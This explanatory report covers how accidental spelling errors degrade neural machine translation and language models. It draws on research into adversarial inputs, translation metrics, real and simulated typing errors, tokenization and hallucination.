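# How common misspellings break neural machine translation

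## What is an accidental adversarial input in machine translation?

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network that has learned from texts and their translations. Online services such as Google Translate use it, and so does anyone who asks a large language model (the kind of network behind a chatbot) to translate a paragraph. These systems work best on correctly spelled text, but people often make spelling mistakes. A mistake that a reader would hardly notice can make the translation wrong or nonsensical. Machine-learning researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has altered slightly, usually on purpose, so that a model fails on it. A misspelling can have the same effect by accident.

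Belinkov and Bisk (2017) give an extreme example in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, using the German version of an old internet joke. The joke is a sentence in scrambled spelling that says the order of letters in a word doesn't matter as long as the first and last stay in place. It begins "Luat eienr Stduie der Cambrdige Unievrstit speilt es kenie Rlloe", scrambled from "Laut einer Studie der Cambridge Universität spielt es keine Rolle" ("According to a study by Cambridge University, it doesn't matter"). A native German speaker who had never seen the joke translated the whole sentence correctly.

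The translation systems mistranslated the scrambled German. The system char2char, whose input and output are single characters, got stuck in a loop and repeated that Cambridge University "is one of the most important features of the Cambridge" University. Nematus, which works with pieces of words, copied most of the German into its English output exactly or almost exactly, and translated "speilt" (a scrambled "plays") as "splashed". The system charCNN, which computes a representation of each word from its letters, recovered "According to" and "Cambridge University" but continued with "a little bit of crude oil in a little bit of recycling". Google Translate's output on 2 February 2018 included "advancing the boulders in a Wrot".

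The sentence is an extreme case. Of its 32 words, 22 are misspelled, including every word of four letters or more, and nobody types like that by accident. Scrambling also slows human readers. Belinkov and Bisk cite a 2006 experiment in which it slowed reading by 11 percent, though they caution that most of the psychological research concerns English. The idea of an accidental adversarial input is meant to capture the large gap between reading a sentence more slowly and producing a translation that mentions crude oil.

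### A definition

A source text (the text to be translated) is an accidental adversarial input if:

1. it differs from its correct spelling by a small, unintended change;
2. a human reader still understands it;
3. the system's translation of it fails, though the same system translates the clean, correctly spelled version acceptably.

The idea behind this comes from Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, who proposed that an adversarial example should leave the meaning of the source text intact and wreck the meaning of the translation. Their own experiments concerned deliberate attacks. But their framework puts no condition on how the altered text came about, so a slip of the finger fits it as well as a search algorithm does. (Intent matters a good deal for other purposes, such as deciding what to defend against.)

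An adversarial input must differ only slightly from the original text and still be understandable to people. With images, these two requirements mostly coincide, because one can alter every pixel by an amount too slight to see. Michel and colleagues point out that in text, a reader can generally see even a single changed letter, and that no standard measure of distance exists for sentences. A small change to a text can also greatly alter its meaning. One of their attack programs took the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?") and replaced the first word with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). A system that then writes "interrogate" has translated the input correctly. Another program produced "Puorquoi", which any French reader takes for "why", so a translation that loses the "why" is a real failure.

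Michel and colleagues turned this into arithmetic. Let $s$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the original source text and the altered one. Let $a$ be the score that the system's translation of the original gets for its similarity to a human reference translation, and $b$ the score that its translation of the altered text gets against the same reference. The relative loss in translation quality is

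$$d = 1 - \frac{b}{a}$$

or zero if the translation got no worse. An alteration counts as a success for the attacker when $s + d > 1$, that is, when the translation has lost more than the source text has. On French sentences going into English through an older type of network, letter swaps left the source similarity at 0.88 and cost the translation 0.20 of its score, a sum of 1.08. Replacing words with related words gave 0.78 and 0.17, which falls short at 0.95. The program picked its swaps to do damage, so the numbers don't describe random typing errors. On the other hand the similarity score here, chrF, compares sequences of characters, and it marks "Puorquoi" down even though no reader is troubled by it. For misspellings, the sum probably understates the mismatch.

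Some cases are hard to classify, such as errors that swap one correct word for another. Belinkov and Bisk's collection of real German errors includes confusions of "sieht" ("sees") with "zieht" ("pulls"). If the rest of the sentence makes clear which word the writer meant, a reader can understand it despite the error, and a translation system should too. If it doesn't, the text is ambiguous, and blaming the system would be unfair. There is also no agreed point at which a worse translation becomes a failed one. In most experiments, researchers avoid setting one. They measure how far average quality falls as errors accumulate, and call a system robust if it falls only a little.

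### How a neural system translates

A program first splits the source text into tokens, the units the network works with. A token can be a word, a character or a byte, but in most systems it is a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. A method such as byte-pair encoding builds that vocabulary in advance by merging letters that often appear next to each other. Common words tend to be a single token, while rarer ones are split into several.

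The network then represents each token as a list of numbers and mixes information between positions, so that the numbers for "bank" come out differently next to "river" than next to "loan". The part that does this for the source text is the encoder. A second part, the decoder, produces the translation one token at a time. At every step it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, given the source text $x$ and the tokens already produced, so that the probability of a whole translation $y$ is a product:

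$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The system picks a likely next token, appends it to the translation and repeats until the most likely next token is one that marks the end. (Many systems build several candidate translations in parallel and choose the best at the end.) This procedure doesn't check the spelling of the source text, and the decoder will produce a continuation however strange the input is. A wrong token also becomes part of the context for every token after it.

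NMT systems come in several kinds, and they don't respond alike to misspellings. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared examples of each:

- **Single-pair systems** translate from one language into one other. The OPUS-MT models, which anyone can download, are of this kind, and those in the comparison have between 74 and 235 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The German–English Nematus system that splashed was one too.
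- **Many-language systems** share one network among many languages, which helps the languages with little training text. NLLB-200 covers 202, and Peters and Martins used a version with 3.3 billion parameters.
- **Large language models** first learn to continue text of all sorts, and their developers then train them to follow instructions. Many have no separate encoder. The source text simply sits in the model's context after a request to translate it, and the translation is the continuation. Peters and Martins tested TowerInstruct, with 7 billion parameters and a specialisation in translation, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

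### Measuring a translation: BLEU and COMET

Nearly every finding about misspellings is the difference between a score for translations of clean text and a score for translations of the same text with errors. Two metrics are used most often to calculate these scores.

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the older metric, BLEU. The metric computes the share of a translation's single words that also occur in a human reference translation, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. It then multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root and lowers the result if the translation is too short. Most papers report the score on a scale from 0 to 100.

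The documentation of Unbabel's *COMET* software contains a pair of sentences that works well as an example (Unbabel is a translation company). The reference is "Can it be delivered between 10 to 15 minutes?" and the system's translation is "Can I receive my food in 10 to 15 minutes?" Counting the question mark as a word, 6 of the translation's 11 words match, along with 4 of 10 pairs, 3 of 9 triples and 2 of 8 sequences of four:

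$$\left(\tfrac{6}{11} \cdot \tfrac{4}{10} \cdot \tfrac{3}{9} \cdot \tfrac{2}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.37$$

So BLEU is about 37, for a translation that a hungry customer would find perfectly adequate. BLEU counts exact matches only and gives no credit for a synonym. (Researchers normally compute it over a whole test set, where such accidents partly even out.)

COMET is a neural network that predicts how human judges would rate a translation. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, built it on a network already trained on text in many languages. It turns the source text, the translation and the reference into one vector each, combines the vectors by multiplication and subtraction, and passes the result to a small network trained to match the judges' ratings as closely as possible. Rei and colleagues also trained a version on pairs of better and worse translations. On a scale where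 1 means that a score always puts the better of two translations first and 0 means that it is right as often as wrong, that version reached 0.43 for English–German and BLEU reached 0.25, both unimpressive results for single sentences.

For the delivery question, a recent COMET model gives the first translation 0.98 out of 1. A second translation in the same documentation, "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", scores 0.96. Its BLEU score, calculated by hand as before, is 43, which is higher than the first translation's, although it asks how long to send the thing for and Unbabel calls it a mistranslation. COMET ranks the two correctly, but it scores the mistranslation only 0.02 below the good translation, so small differences on this scale can mean a lot.

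Peters and Martins used Unbabel's 2022 version of COMET, *wmt22-comet-da* (usually called COMET-22), and multiplied its scores by 100. All their systems scored between 84.6 and 90.0 on clean text. When they scored translations of misspelled text, they gave COMET the clean source so that the misspellings wouldn't also affect the metric.

A ten-point loss means something different in BLEU than in COMET-22, although both scores now seem to run from 0 to 100. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar et al., 2024) compared score differences with human judgments for 6,530 pairs of translation systems. To agree with humans on the better system 80 percent of the time, BLEU needed a difference of 2.34 points and COMET-22 only 0.56. A conversion rate can't fix this, because the scores also differ in reliability. COMET-22 reached 90 percent agreement at a difference of 0.94 points, while BLEU never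 reached it. BLEU is especially poor at comparing systems that different teams built independently. A two-point BLEU difference between such systems predicted the human judgment about 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

Kocmi and colleagues studied small differences between working systems, whereas misspellings can lower scores by tens of points. They lacked the data to say whether a one-point difference means the same at a score of 20 as at 60. Readers can safely compare scores only within one experiment, because comparing a BLEU loss reported in 2018 with a COMET loss reported in 2025 does not measure progress.

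### Natural and synthetic noise

Researchers call the errors in a text noise. It is natural if people really made the errors and synthetic if a program inserted them.

Synthetic noise is easy to produce in any amount. Belinkov and Bisk's program could turn "noise" into "nosie" (two neighbouring letters swapped), "nisoe" (everything between the first and last letters shuffled), "iones" (the whole word shuffled) or "noide" (one letter replaced by its neighbour on the keyboard). Peters and Martins swapped, doubled, dropped or replaced letters in 10 to 100 percent of the words. Every misspelled sentence then has a correct version with the same reference translation, and the experimenter knows exactly how much noise was added. The programs don't produce the errors of people who spell by ear, such as German "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

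To create natural noise, Belinkov and Bisk collected errors from Wikipedia's edit histories in French, edit histories and learners' texts in German, and learners' essays in Czech. They had no misspelled texts with translations, so they inserted the errors into transcripts of TED talks, replacing every word for which they had a recorded error. This changed 41 percent of the words in the French test set, 40 percent in the German and 51 percent in the Czech. The noise is natural in the limited sense that the errors are real, but some are mistakes of grammar rather than spelling, and the experimenters chose how often they appear.

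Text that people actually posted avoids this problem, but its effect on translation is hard to measure cleanly. That requires the original post, a corrected copy and a professional translation, and Peters and Martins knew of no collection with all three. Instead, they used Reddit posts with translations but no corrections, and posts, mostly from Twitter, with corrections but no translations. Neither kind of noise is enough by itself, so a claim about misspellings is better supported when the results from both agree.

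In 2017 and 2018, Belinkov and Bisk's systems translated much worse when the input contained natural or synthetic spelling errors, and results like theirs established the view that neural machine translation is brittle. In a July 2025 ACL paper, Peters and Martins challenged that view for multilingual systems and large language models. However, *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 models and still found noticeable losses in performance from typos in both small and large ones.

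## What spelling mistakes do people make, and how often?

In the experiments described so far, between a tenth and nearly all of the words contained errors. Whether the results apply to an ordinary email depends on which mistakes people make and how many remain when the text reaches a translation system.

### Kinds of mistake

Typing slips take four basic forms. A typist hits the key next to the right one (replacement), hits a neighbouring key as well as the right one (insertion), or misses a key altogether (deletion). A typist may also swap two letters (transposition), often because one hand got ahead of the other. People also make mistakes that aren't typing slips, such as spelling a word the way it sounds, or leaving out an accent or an umlaut because they don't know it belongs there.

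| Mistake | Intended | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | road | riad |
| Insertion | green | greenm |
| Deletion | committee | commitee |
| Transposition | furiously | furioulsy |
| Phonetic spelling | gekriegt (German, "got") | gekrigt |
| Missing diacritic | natürlich (German, "of course") | naturlich |
| Another real word | sting | string |

The rows overlap. "Commitee" could come from a missed key or from a writer who thinks the word has one t, and we can't tell which from the text alone. "String" is an insertion that happens to produce another English word. A spell-checker that only looks words up in a dictionary will miss errors of this kind. Transposing two letters turns German "Deine" ("your") into "Diene" ("serve"), so the translation system receives a correctly spelled sentence that the writer didn't intend.

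Belinkov and Bisk sorted about 40 of their collected German errors by hand. Phonetic errors, such as "Tud" for "Tut", made up 34 percent. The two spellings sound alike because German speakers pronounce a final d as t. Another 32 percent were omissions, and the rest included wrong verb forms, transpositions and inserted letters. With so few examples, either of the two largest shares could easily be ten percentage points off. These two groups also overlap. Belinkov and Bisk counted "erfaren" for "erfahren" ("to experience") as an omission, but the missing h is silent, so a writer spelling by ear would leave it out too.

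Even so, about two thirds of the real errors in the sample were of kinds missing from their synthetic noise, because none of the programs that generated it dropped letters or spelled words as they sound.

The mix of errors depends heavily on their source. The French errors came from Wikipedia edits, covered 65,156 different words and were mostly wrong accents, confused homophones (different words that sound the same) and wrong verb endings. The Czech errors came from learners of the language and covered 6,036 words. They included confusing voiced and voiceless consonants, such as z and s, and getting word endings and capital letters wrong. The German errors came from both Wikipedia edits and learners' texts but covered only 1,344 words.

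Both kinds of source are skewed. An edit history contains only the mistakes that a later editor noticed and fixed, and language learners make mistakes that native speakers rarely do. Belinkov and Bisk also collected only pairs of right and wrong spellings, without the surrounding correct text, so their data can't be used to measure how often a mistake occurs.

### Errors at the keyboard

For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues recorded 168,960 volunteers who each copied 15 English sentences, nearly all of them on a desktop or laptop keyboard. The volunteers made about 2.3 corrections per sentence, but the finished sentences still differed from the originals by an average of 1.17 percent of their characters. The fastest tenth of typists left fewer characters wrong (0.71 percent) than the slowest tenth (1.78 percent).

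In *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), 37,370 phone users typed sentences from the same set and left 2.34 percent of characters wrong, twice the desktop rate. They also pressed backspace less often, 1.89 times per sentence, perhaps because mistakes are harder to fix on a phone. Autocorrection doesn't seem to have improved accuracy much. People who used it without any other typing aid were faster than those who used no aids (43 words per minute against 35), but they left about as many errors (2.4 percent against 2.3). People chose their own settings, so this comparison can't show how autocorrection would affect any one typist.

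Of the errors that people left uncorrected on phones, 56 percent were replacements, 33 percent omissions and 11 percent insertions. Replacements were also the most common error in a closer analysis of 783 typists on desktop keyboards, which included mistakes the typists later fixed. Neither study gives a figure for transpositions. Their measure counts the letters that must be added, removed or replaced to restore the original, so "furioulsy" counts as two errors.

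These are rates per character, and a translation system's trouble is better expressed per word. If each character went wrong independently, the chance of at least one error in a five-letter word would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0117)^5 \approx 0.057$$

or about 6 percent on a desktop keyboard and, by the same sum, 11 percent on a phone. Both figures are probably too high as rates of misspelling. Someone who forgets a whole word while copying adds one error for every letter in it, and a wrong comma or capital counts as well.

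The studies are good evidence about typing slips but almost none about spelling by ear, because the correct spelling was on the screen and volunteers who couldn't spell "committee" had little opportunity to show it. The setting and the sample also distort the results. The volunteers had come to a typing-test website and were trying to be fast. Most were young, Americans were the largest national group in both studies, and 72 percent of the desktop volunteers had taken a typing course.

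### Errors in text that people posted

Posted text contains both accidental slips and errors made because the writer didn't know the spelling, except for those the writer corrected before posting. Peters and Martins used MTNT, a collection of Reddit text, in their experiments, and they cite its creators' estimate that 2.18 percent of its English tokens (roughly words) are misspelled. That rate is higher than in formal writing, but much lower than Reddit's reputation might suggest.

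In MultiLexNorm, a collection of hand-corrected social media posts, annotators changed 6.9 percent of the words in English, 7.7 percent in Spanish and 8.9 percent in German. These figures cover more than misspellings, because the annotators replaced non-standard forms in general, including deliberate abbreviations such as "u" for "you". The rate of true misspellings must therefore be lower, but the totals don't show by how much.

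A rate of 2.18 percent sounds negligible until one asks how many sentences it touches. Suppose that every word has the same chance of being misspelled, independently of the others. The chance that a 20-word sentence contains at least one misspelling is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.0218)^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So about 36 percent of such sentences would contain an error, with 29 percent of all sentences having exactly one misspelled word and 7 percent having two or more. By the same arithmetic, 76 percent of 20-word sentences would contain a non-standard word at the English MultiLexNorm rate.

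Spelling errors tend to cluster, because writers who are careless, dyslexic or working in a second language may make several mistakes in a row, while other people make none for pages. Clustered errors fall into fewer sentences than independent ones would, so 36 percent is better read as an upper limit for that error rate. The calculation is still useful for judging experiments. A test that misspells 10 percent of words, the lowest rate that Peters and Martins used, averages two errors per 20-word sentence, while the typical affected Reddit sentence has one. Tests that misspell 40 percent of words or more show how systems break, but they show little about what an ordinary user will see.

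### Imitating a typist

Data on real errors is scarce for most languages, so researchers who want to compare many languages need a program that generates plausible errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces *MULTYPO*, a generator that attempts this for 12 languages. It takes a clean text and a chosen noise rate, which determines how many errors to insert, and makes three random choices for each error.

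It picks a word, favouring long ones, because long words attract more typos. The probability of picking word $w_i$ is proportional to the square root of its length in letters:

$$P(w_i) = \frac{\sqrt{|w_i|}}{\sum_j \sqrt{|w_j|}}$$

The paper's sample sentence is "Colorless green ideas smell furiously". Its two nine-letter words have a weight of 3 each and its three five-letter words about 2.24 each, so "furiously" has a 24 percent chance of getting the first typo and "green" has an 18 percent chance. A word's weight drops by half once it has an error, so later typos are more likely to fall on other words.

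The program then picks a position within the word. It never alters the first letter, since typists seldom get it wrong, and the weight rises steadily from 0.1 at the second letter to 0.2 at the last. Finally, it picks the type of error, with a probability of 15.25 percent for insertion and 28.25 percent each for replacement, deletion and transposition. A replacement must come from the key directly to the left or right on that language's keyboard. Two letters can change places only if different hands type them, as with the l and s of "furioulsy". The program leaves numbers alone, whether in digits or in words, so that a typo can't change the facts of a question.

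MULTYPO's mix of error types may not be realistic. Replacements made up over half of the errors left in text typed on phones, twice their share in MULTYPO, although the phone figure may include some transpositions counted as pairs of replacements. MULTYPO also imitates only typing slips, so it would produce "gekrigt" only by chance, through a random deletion.

To find out whether the errors look human, the researchers took 30 sentences per language and gave half to MULTYPO and half to a cruder program that made the same four types of error without regard to the keyboard. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos in each sentence looked natural. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of MULTYPO's 15 sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the cruder program's. The German averages were 8.9 and 5.3. MULTYPO did significantly better in 11 of the 12 languages, though in Tamil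 only by 6.1 to 5.1.

Arabic was the exception. The judges accepted 6.0 of MULTYPO's sentences and 6.6 of the cruder program's, a difference small enough to be chance. A lack of qualified judges probably doesn't explain this, since 11 of the 15 were native or near-native speakers, a larger share than for Georgian or Armenian, where MULTYPO did much better than the cruder program. Judgments by a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also showed no significant difference for Arabic. The researchers suspect that the algorithm misses something about the language, but they haven't identified what. Results based on MULTYPO's Arabic typos are therefore less trustworthy than those for the other languages.

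Even in English, people found a third of the sentences unnatural, partly because the test added so much noise. It used rates of 10, 40 and 70 percent, and hardly anyone makes typos in 70 percent of their words. In every language for which the researchers broke down the results by rate, the judges found sentences less natural as the rate rose.

### When the keyboard doesn't type the text

MULTYPO covers languages in which a key press puts a letter on the screen. Korean fits this description less neatly because its letters combine into syllable blocks, so one wrong key changes part of a block. Peters and Martins handled this by splitting the blocks into single keystrokes before adding errors. Japanese and Chinese need an entirely different approach.

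A person writing Japanese on a computer usually types the sound of a word in Roman letters. Software called an input method editor turns the letters into kana, the Japanese syllable signs, and then offers kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, with that pronunciation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (Mibayashi and Ohshima, 2026) shows how a typing error can change the result. Typing "sanka" gives 参加, "participation", but transposing the last two letters to make "sanak" gives 三亜k, two unrelated characters and a stray k. An English reader can see "furiously" in "furioulsy", but a reader of 三亜k has to work back to the keystrokes to guess the word, because the conversion has replaced all of it.

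The typist can also press every key correctly but accept the wrong suggestion. 酸化 ("oxidation") is pronounced "sanka" too, for example. The result is a correctly spelled word that may have nothing to do with the subject. People also commonly type an English word while the converter is still on, which turns "minecraft" into a jumble of kana and Roman letters.

Mibayashi and Ohshima added simulated typing and conversion errors to 384 multiple-choice questions and tested 11 language models with 0.5 to 20 billion parameters on them. The models averaged 60.9 percent correct on the questions without errors. Transposed keystrokes lowered the average to 56.2 percent and replaced keystrokes to 54.2 percent. Wrong homophones lowered it only to 60.5 percent, and English words mangled by the converter did not change it.

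The homophone result may not apply to translation. In one question, the error changed "currently" (genzai) into "original sin" (also genzai), so the question was about the Nintendo consoles of "2024 original sin". A model could still choose the right console because the rest of the question and the answer options were intact. A translation system has no answer options and has to translate "original sin" somehow. The keystroke errors may instead be more harmful than real ones, because the program replaced a consonant with any other consonant. It turned "tango" ("word") into "hango", for example, although t and h aren't neighbours on the keyboard. The experiment is better evidence of what Japanese errors look like than of how much they would harm a translation.

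Chinese has the same two weak points. Most people type pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Roman letters, and then choose from a list of characters, so they can mistype the pinyin or pick the wrong characters. For instance, typing "quanli" without tone marks brings up both 权利 ("rights") and 权力 ("power"). Mibayashi and Ohshima cite READIN, a Chinese test set that includes pinyin mistakes. A program that only swaps or deletes characters would not reproduce these mistakes, because they happen before any character exists.

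## Why can one wrong letter change a translation?

A translation network works on tokens rather than letters, so one wrong letter can replace every token in a word. The network must then translate from tokens that rarely appeared together in its training data, and a small error in the input can become a larger one in the translation.

### How a misspelled word breaks into pieces

Byte-pair encoding (BPE), which most of today's language models use to split text, starts from a large collection of text split into bytes, which for English are single letters. A program finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges it into a new symbol and repeats this many thousands of times. To split new text, a program called the tokenizer starts from bytes again and applies the learned merges in their original order, so the same word always comes out in the same pieces (Zheng, Liu and colleagues,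 *Broken Tokens?*, 2025).

A toy example with only four merges shows what a misspelling does. Suppose the list is n+o, i+s, no+is, nois+e, in that order:

| Spelling | After n+o | After i+s | After no+is | After nois+e | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | no·i·s·e | no·is·e | nois·e | noise | 1 |
| nosie | no·s·i·e | no·s·i·e | no·s·i·e | no·s·i·e | 4 |
| noide | no·i·d·e | no·i·d·e | no·i·d·e | no·i·d·e | 4 |
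| noisee | no·i·s·e·e | no·is·e·e | nois·e·e | noise·e | 2 |
| noiise | no·i·i·s·e | no·i·is·e | no·i·is·e | no·i·is·e | 4 |

"Nosie" has all the letters of "noise", but its s comes before its i. There is no "is" to merge, so the last two merges can't happen either. "Noide" fails for the same reason. Doubling the final e does much less damage, because "noise" stays whole and is followed by an extra e. Doubling the i puts the extra letter between "no" and "is", so the word splits into pieces again. The damage therefore depends on an error's position as well as its type.

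Real tokenizers have far more merges, so the pieces tend to be longer, and some are themselves words. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives a Turkish example. If the space in "gün sayısı" ("day count") lands one letter too late, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". The last two are the Turkish words for "month" and "heat". But a misspelling that is common enough in the tokenizer's training text, such as "teh", may get its own token.

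The network looks up a separate list of numbers, or vector, for each of "noise", "no", "s", "i" and "e", and nothing in the lookup records that they share letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025) conclude in *Typoglycemia under the Hood* that if "person" is a single token, its scrambled form "peorsn" is effectively an arbitrary new item to the model rather than a damaged version of a familiar one.

That is probably too strong for large models. Zheng and colleagues cite research that found token vectors hold a good deal of information about spelling, especially in larger models. One explanation is that a network needs spelling to connect related words. For instance, GPT-2's tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so the two words share no tokens.

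### What segmentation explains

Peters and Martins counted the average number of tokens per word for the four systems in their comparison, on clean text and on text with neighbouring-key errors:

| Tokenizer | English, clean | English, with errors | Korean, clean | Korean, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 1.25 | 2.71 | 1.75 | 2.93 |
| NLLB | 1.40 | 2.20 | 2.03 | 3.02 |
| Tower | 1.42 | 2.47 | 6.37 | 7.44 |
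| GPT-3.5 | 1.24 | 2.23 | 4.17 | 5.12 |

Spelling errors increased the number of tokens in every case. Even dropping letters, which shortens the text, produced more tokens, and a sentence with more tokens takes longer to translate.

The increase in the number of pieces does not determine how much quality a translation loses. For English, the count rose by 80 percent for GPT-3.5, 117 percent for OPUS, and 57 percent for NLLB. Yet GPT-3.5 coped better than NLLB, and OPUS lost far more quality than GPT-3.5, more than the difference in their counts would explain.

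Tower splits even clean Korean into more than six tokens per word, close to single bytes, so an error leaves more of the original sequence intact. With two letters swapped in every word, the overlap between the clean and misspelled token sequences was 50.0 out of 100 for Tower and 27.6 for NLLB. But Tower still lost slightly more quality than NLLB when it translated that text into English.

These systems also differ in size, design and training text, any of which could matter more than the tokenizer. Altıntaş and colleagues removed those differences by training 14 language models of about one billion parameters each, with the same design, starting values and sources of training text but different tokenizers. They gave the models 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France. Native speakers translated the questions from English into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and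 Turkish and wrote altered versions in all five languages.

The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a fall from 80 to 68 percent correct counts as 0.15. Typos, misplaced spaces, scanning errors and look-alike characters caused an average loss of 0.15 in English and 0.21 in the other four languages. The loss was 0.31 for text entered with the wrong keyboard or alphabet, as when someone types Turkish "ş" as "s". It was 0.44 for changes to accents and vowel marks, although this category includes the optional vowel marks of Farsi, which aren't mistakes.

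The model with the tokenizer from Aya, a family of multilingual models, lost the most from typos and similar noise in English (0.19) and tied with Gemma 2's for the largest loss in the other languages (0.25). The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer lost the least in English (0.10) and tied for the smallest loss in the other languages (0.18), although TokenMonster's vocabulary was built from English text alone and, at 32,000 tokens, is about an eighth the size of Aya's. Altıntaş and colleagues found that neither vocabulary size nor the number of tokens per word explained the differences. They suspect that TokenMonster benefits from splitting a word the same way whether or not it is capitalized or follows a space, but the tokenizers they compared differ in too many ways to test this.

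They also conclude that the choice of tokenizer matters more than model size. Three models that differed only in size, with 0.3, 1 and 7 billion parameters, had average losses of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Typos and similar noise were the exception to this pattern, so the conclusion is weakest for the errors this report covers. All the tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than translations.

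A misspelling changes both a word's letters and how the tokenizer splits it. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of splitting alone by keeping every word correctly spelled but feeding it to the models in unusual pieces. This is possible because a vocabulary that contains "cat" also contains "c" and "at". They tested three models trained to follow instructions on 20 sets of tasks. With random splits, Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 kept 73.1 percent. With every word split into single characters, they kept 90.8, 79.4 and 62.0 percent, respectively.

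These models were never trained on such splits, so at least the better ones can put a word together from pieces they don't normally receive. In a further test, Llama 3.1 had to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, and it succeeded 92 percent of the time. But when given two words, one misspelled and the other only split oddly, it picked the misspelled one 55.8 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

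Segmentation can therefore turn a small misspelling into a large change in the network's input. How much the translation suffers also depends on the network, since one network can correctly translate pieces that another mistranslates.

### Why models that work with letters fail too

A system that takes single letters as input avoids the problem of broken tokens, and "nosie" differs from "noise" in only two positions. But the character-based systems that Belinkov and Bisk tested also broke down on misspelled text, because they had learned patterns of letters instead.

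Belinkov and Bisk's charCNN system slides 1,000 filters along each word. Each filter covers six characters at a time and responds strongly when they resemble the pattern it learned in training. The system keeps only each filter's strongest response in the word. A single wrong letter can disturb many of these responses. An eleven-letter word such as "translation" contains six stretches of six letters, and an error in its middle letter falls in all of them. Belinkov and Bisk expected neighbouring-key errors to be easier to handle than scrambled words because most of the word stays intact, but they note that the new character often breaks the learned pattern.

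Training the system on misspelled text changed its filters. After training on completely scrambled words, each filter gave nearly equal weight to all six positions, so it roughly added up the letters without regard to their order. After training on keyboard errors or real mistakes, the weights varied much more. Filters learn the regularities in their training text, and training on clean text doesn't teach them to tolerate a wrong letter.

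Working with bytes also gave mixed results in the tokenizer experiment. The model with the byte-based tokenizer ByT5 lost 0.04 from spelling and grammar mistakes in English, the smallest loss of any model. It lost 0.14 from typos and similar noise, about the same as the average model.

### When context restores the word

A reader who sees "form" in "I am originally form New York" easily corrects it using the rest of the sentence. To measure how much the surrounding words can help, Sperduti and Moreo looked for English words that become identical if one ignores the order of their inner letters, such as "form" and "from". In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, only 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words matched another word in this way.

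Sperduti and Moreo then took 2.55 million sentences that contain one of these words and replaced the word with a blank. BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, picked the right word from the candidates in 96.58 percent of cases. It was almost always right when choosing between "could" and "cloud", which differ in grammar as well as meaning.

Context helped much less when both words fit. When the missing word was "spectre", BERT chose it over "sceptre" only 39 percent of the time. For "enquire", it was right 47.5 percent of the time, because the alternative was the name "Enrique", and a name is also possible in a sentence like "I enquire, as I sit down on the floor beside him".

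The high average is a best case for a translation system. BERT never had to process a misspelled word, the rest of the sentence was clean, and the experiment supplied a short list of candidates. Very common words such as "from" also make up a large part of the 2.55 million sentences. A real system must first detect the error, and every further misspelling in the sentence removes some of the context it could use. Sperduti and Moreo also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that large language models recover scrambled words mainly from their form and less from their context.

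### How the error reaches the translation

When an encoder mixes information between tokens, an unfamiliar token also affects how the surrounding words are represented. Sometimes the translation has little or no connection to the source text. Researchers call this a hallucination.

In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues examined what happens inside the network in such cases. They trained an English–Chinese system on 18 million sentence pairs, picked 50,000 of the English sentences and deleted letters at random. In 623 cases, the system translated the original reasonably well, but its translation of the misspelled version had almost nothing in common with the first.

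One of these texts was about Republicans Abroad, which wasn't holding an election of its own. Five of its 25 words were missing a letter, as in "Repulicans" and "runing". The Chinese output was a sentence, like one from a web forum's rules, about the right of administrators to keep or delete comments.

Xu and colleagues found that the decoder still uses the source text when it hallucinates. They used a technique that divides the credit for each new token between the source tokens and the tokens already produced, so that the shares add up to 1. The source text's share was about 0.1 larger in hallucinations than in good translations, which contradicts the obvious guess that the decoder stops using the source and continues from its own output.

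In a good translation, the most influential source tokens change as the decoder works through the sentence. In a hallucination, a few tokens dominated, mostly near the beginning of the source, and they stayed almost the same throughout, even though the missing letters were scattered over the whole sentence.

The finding seems to hold beyond artificial errors. Xu and colleagues trained a small program to recognise this pattern in about 1,000 altered and unaltered sentences, and it also identified hallucinations in translations of ordinary text. It scored 0.91 for German–English and 0.97 for English–Chinese, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

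Training also prepares a system poorly for continuing after its own mistakes. During training, the decoder usually continues from a correct translation, but in use it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and Sennrich (2020) in which a training method designed to reduce exposure bias also reduced hallucinations. That experiment dealt with unfamiliar subject matter, so it is only indirect evidence about misspellings.

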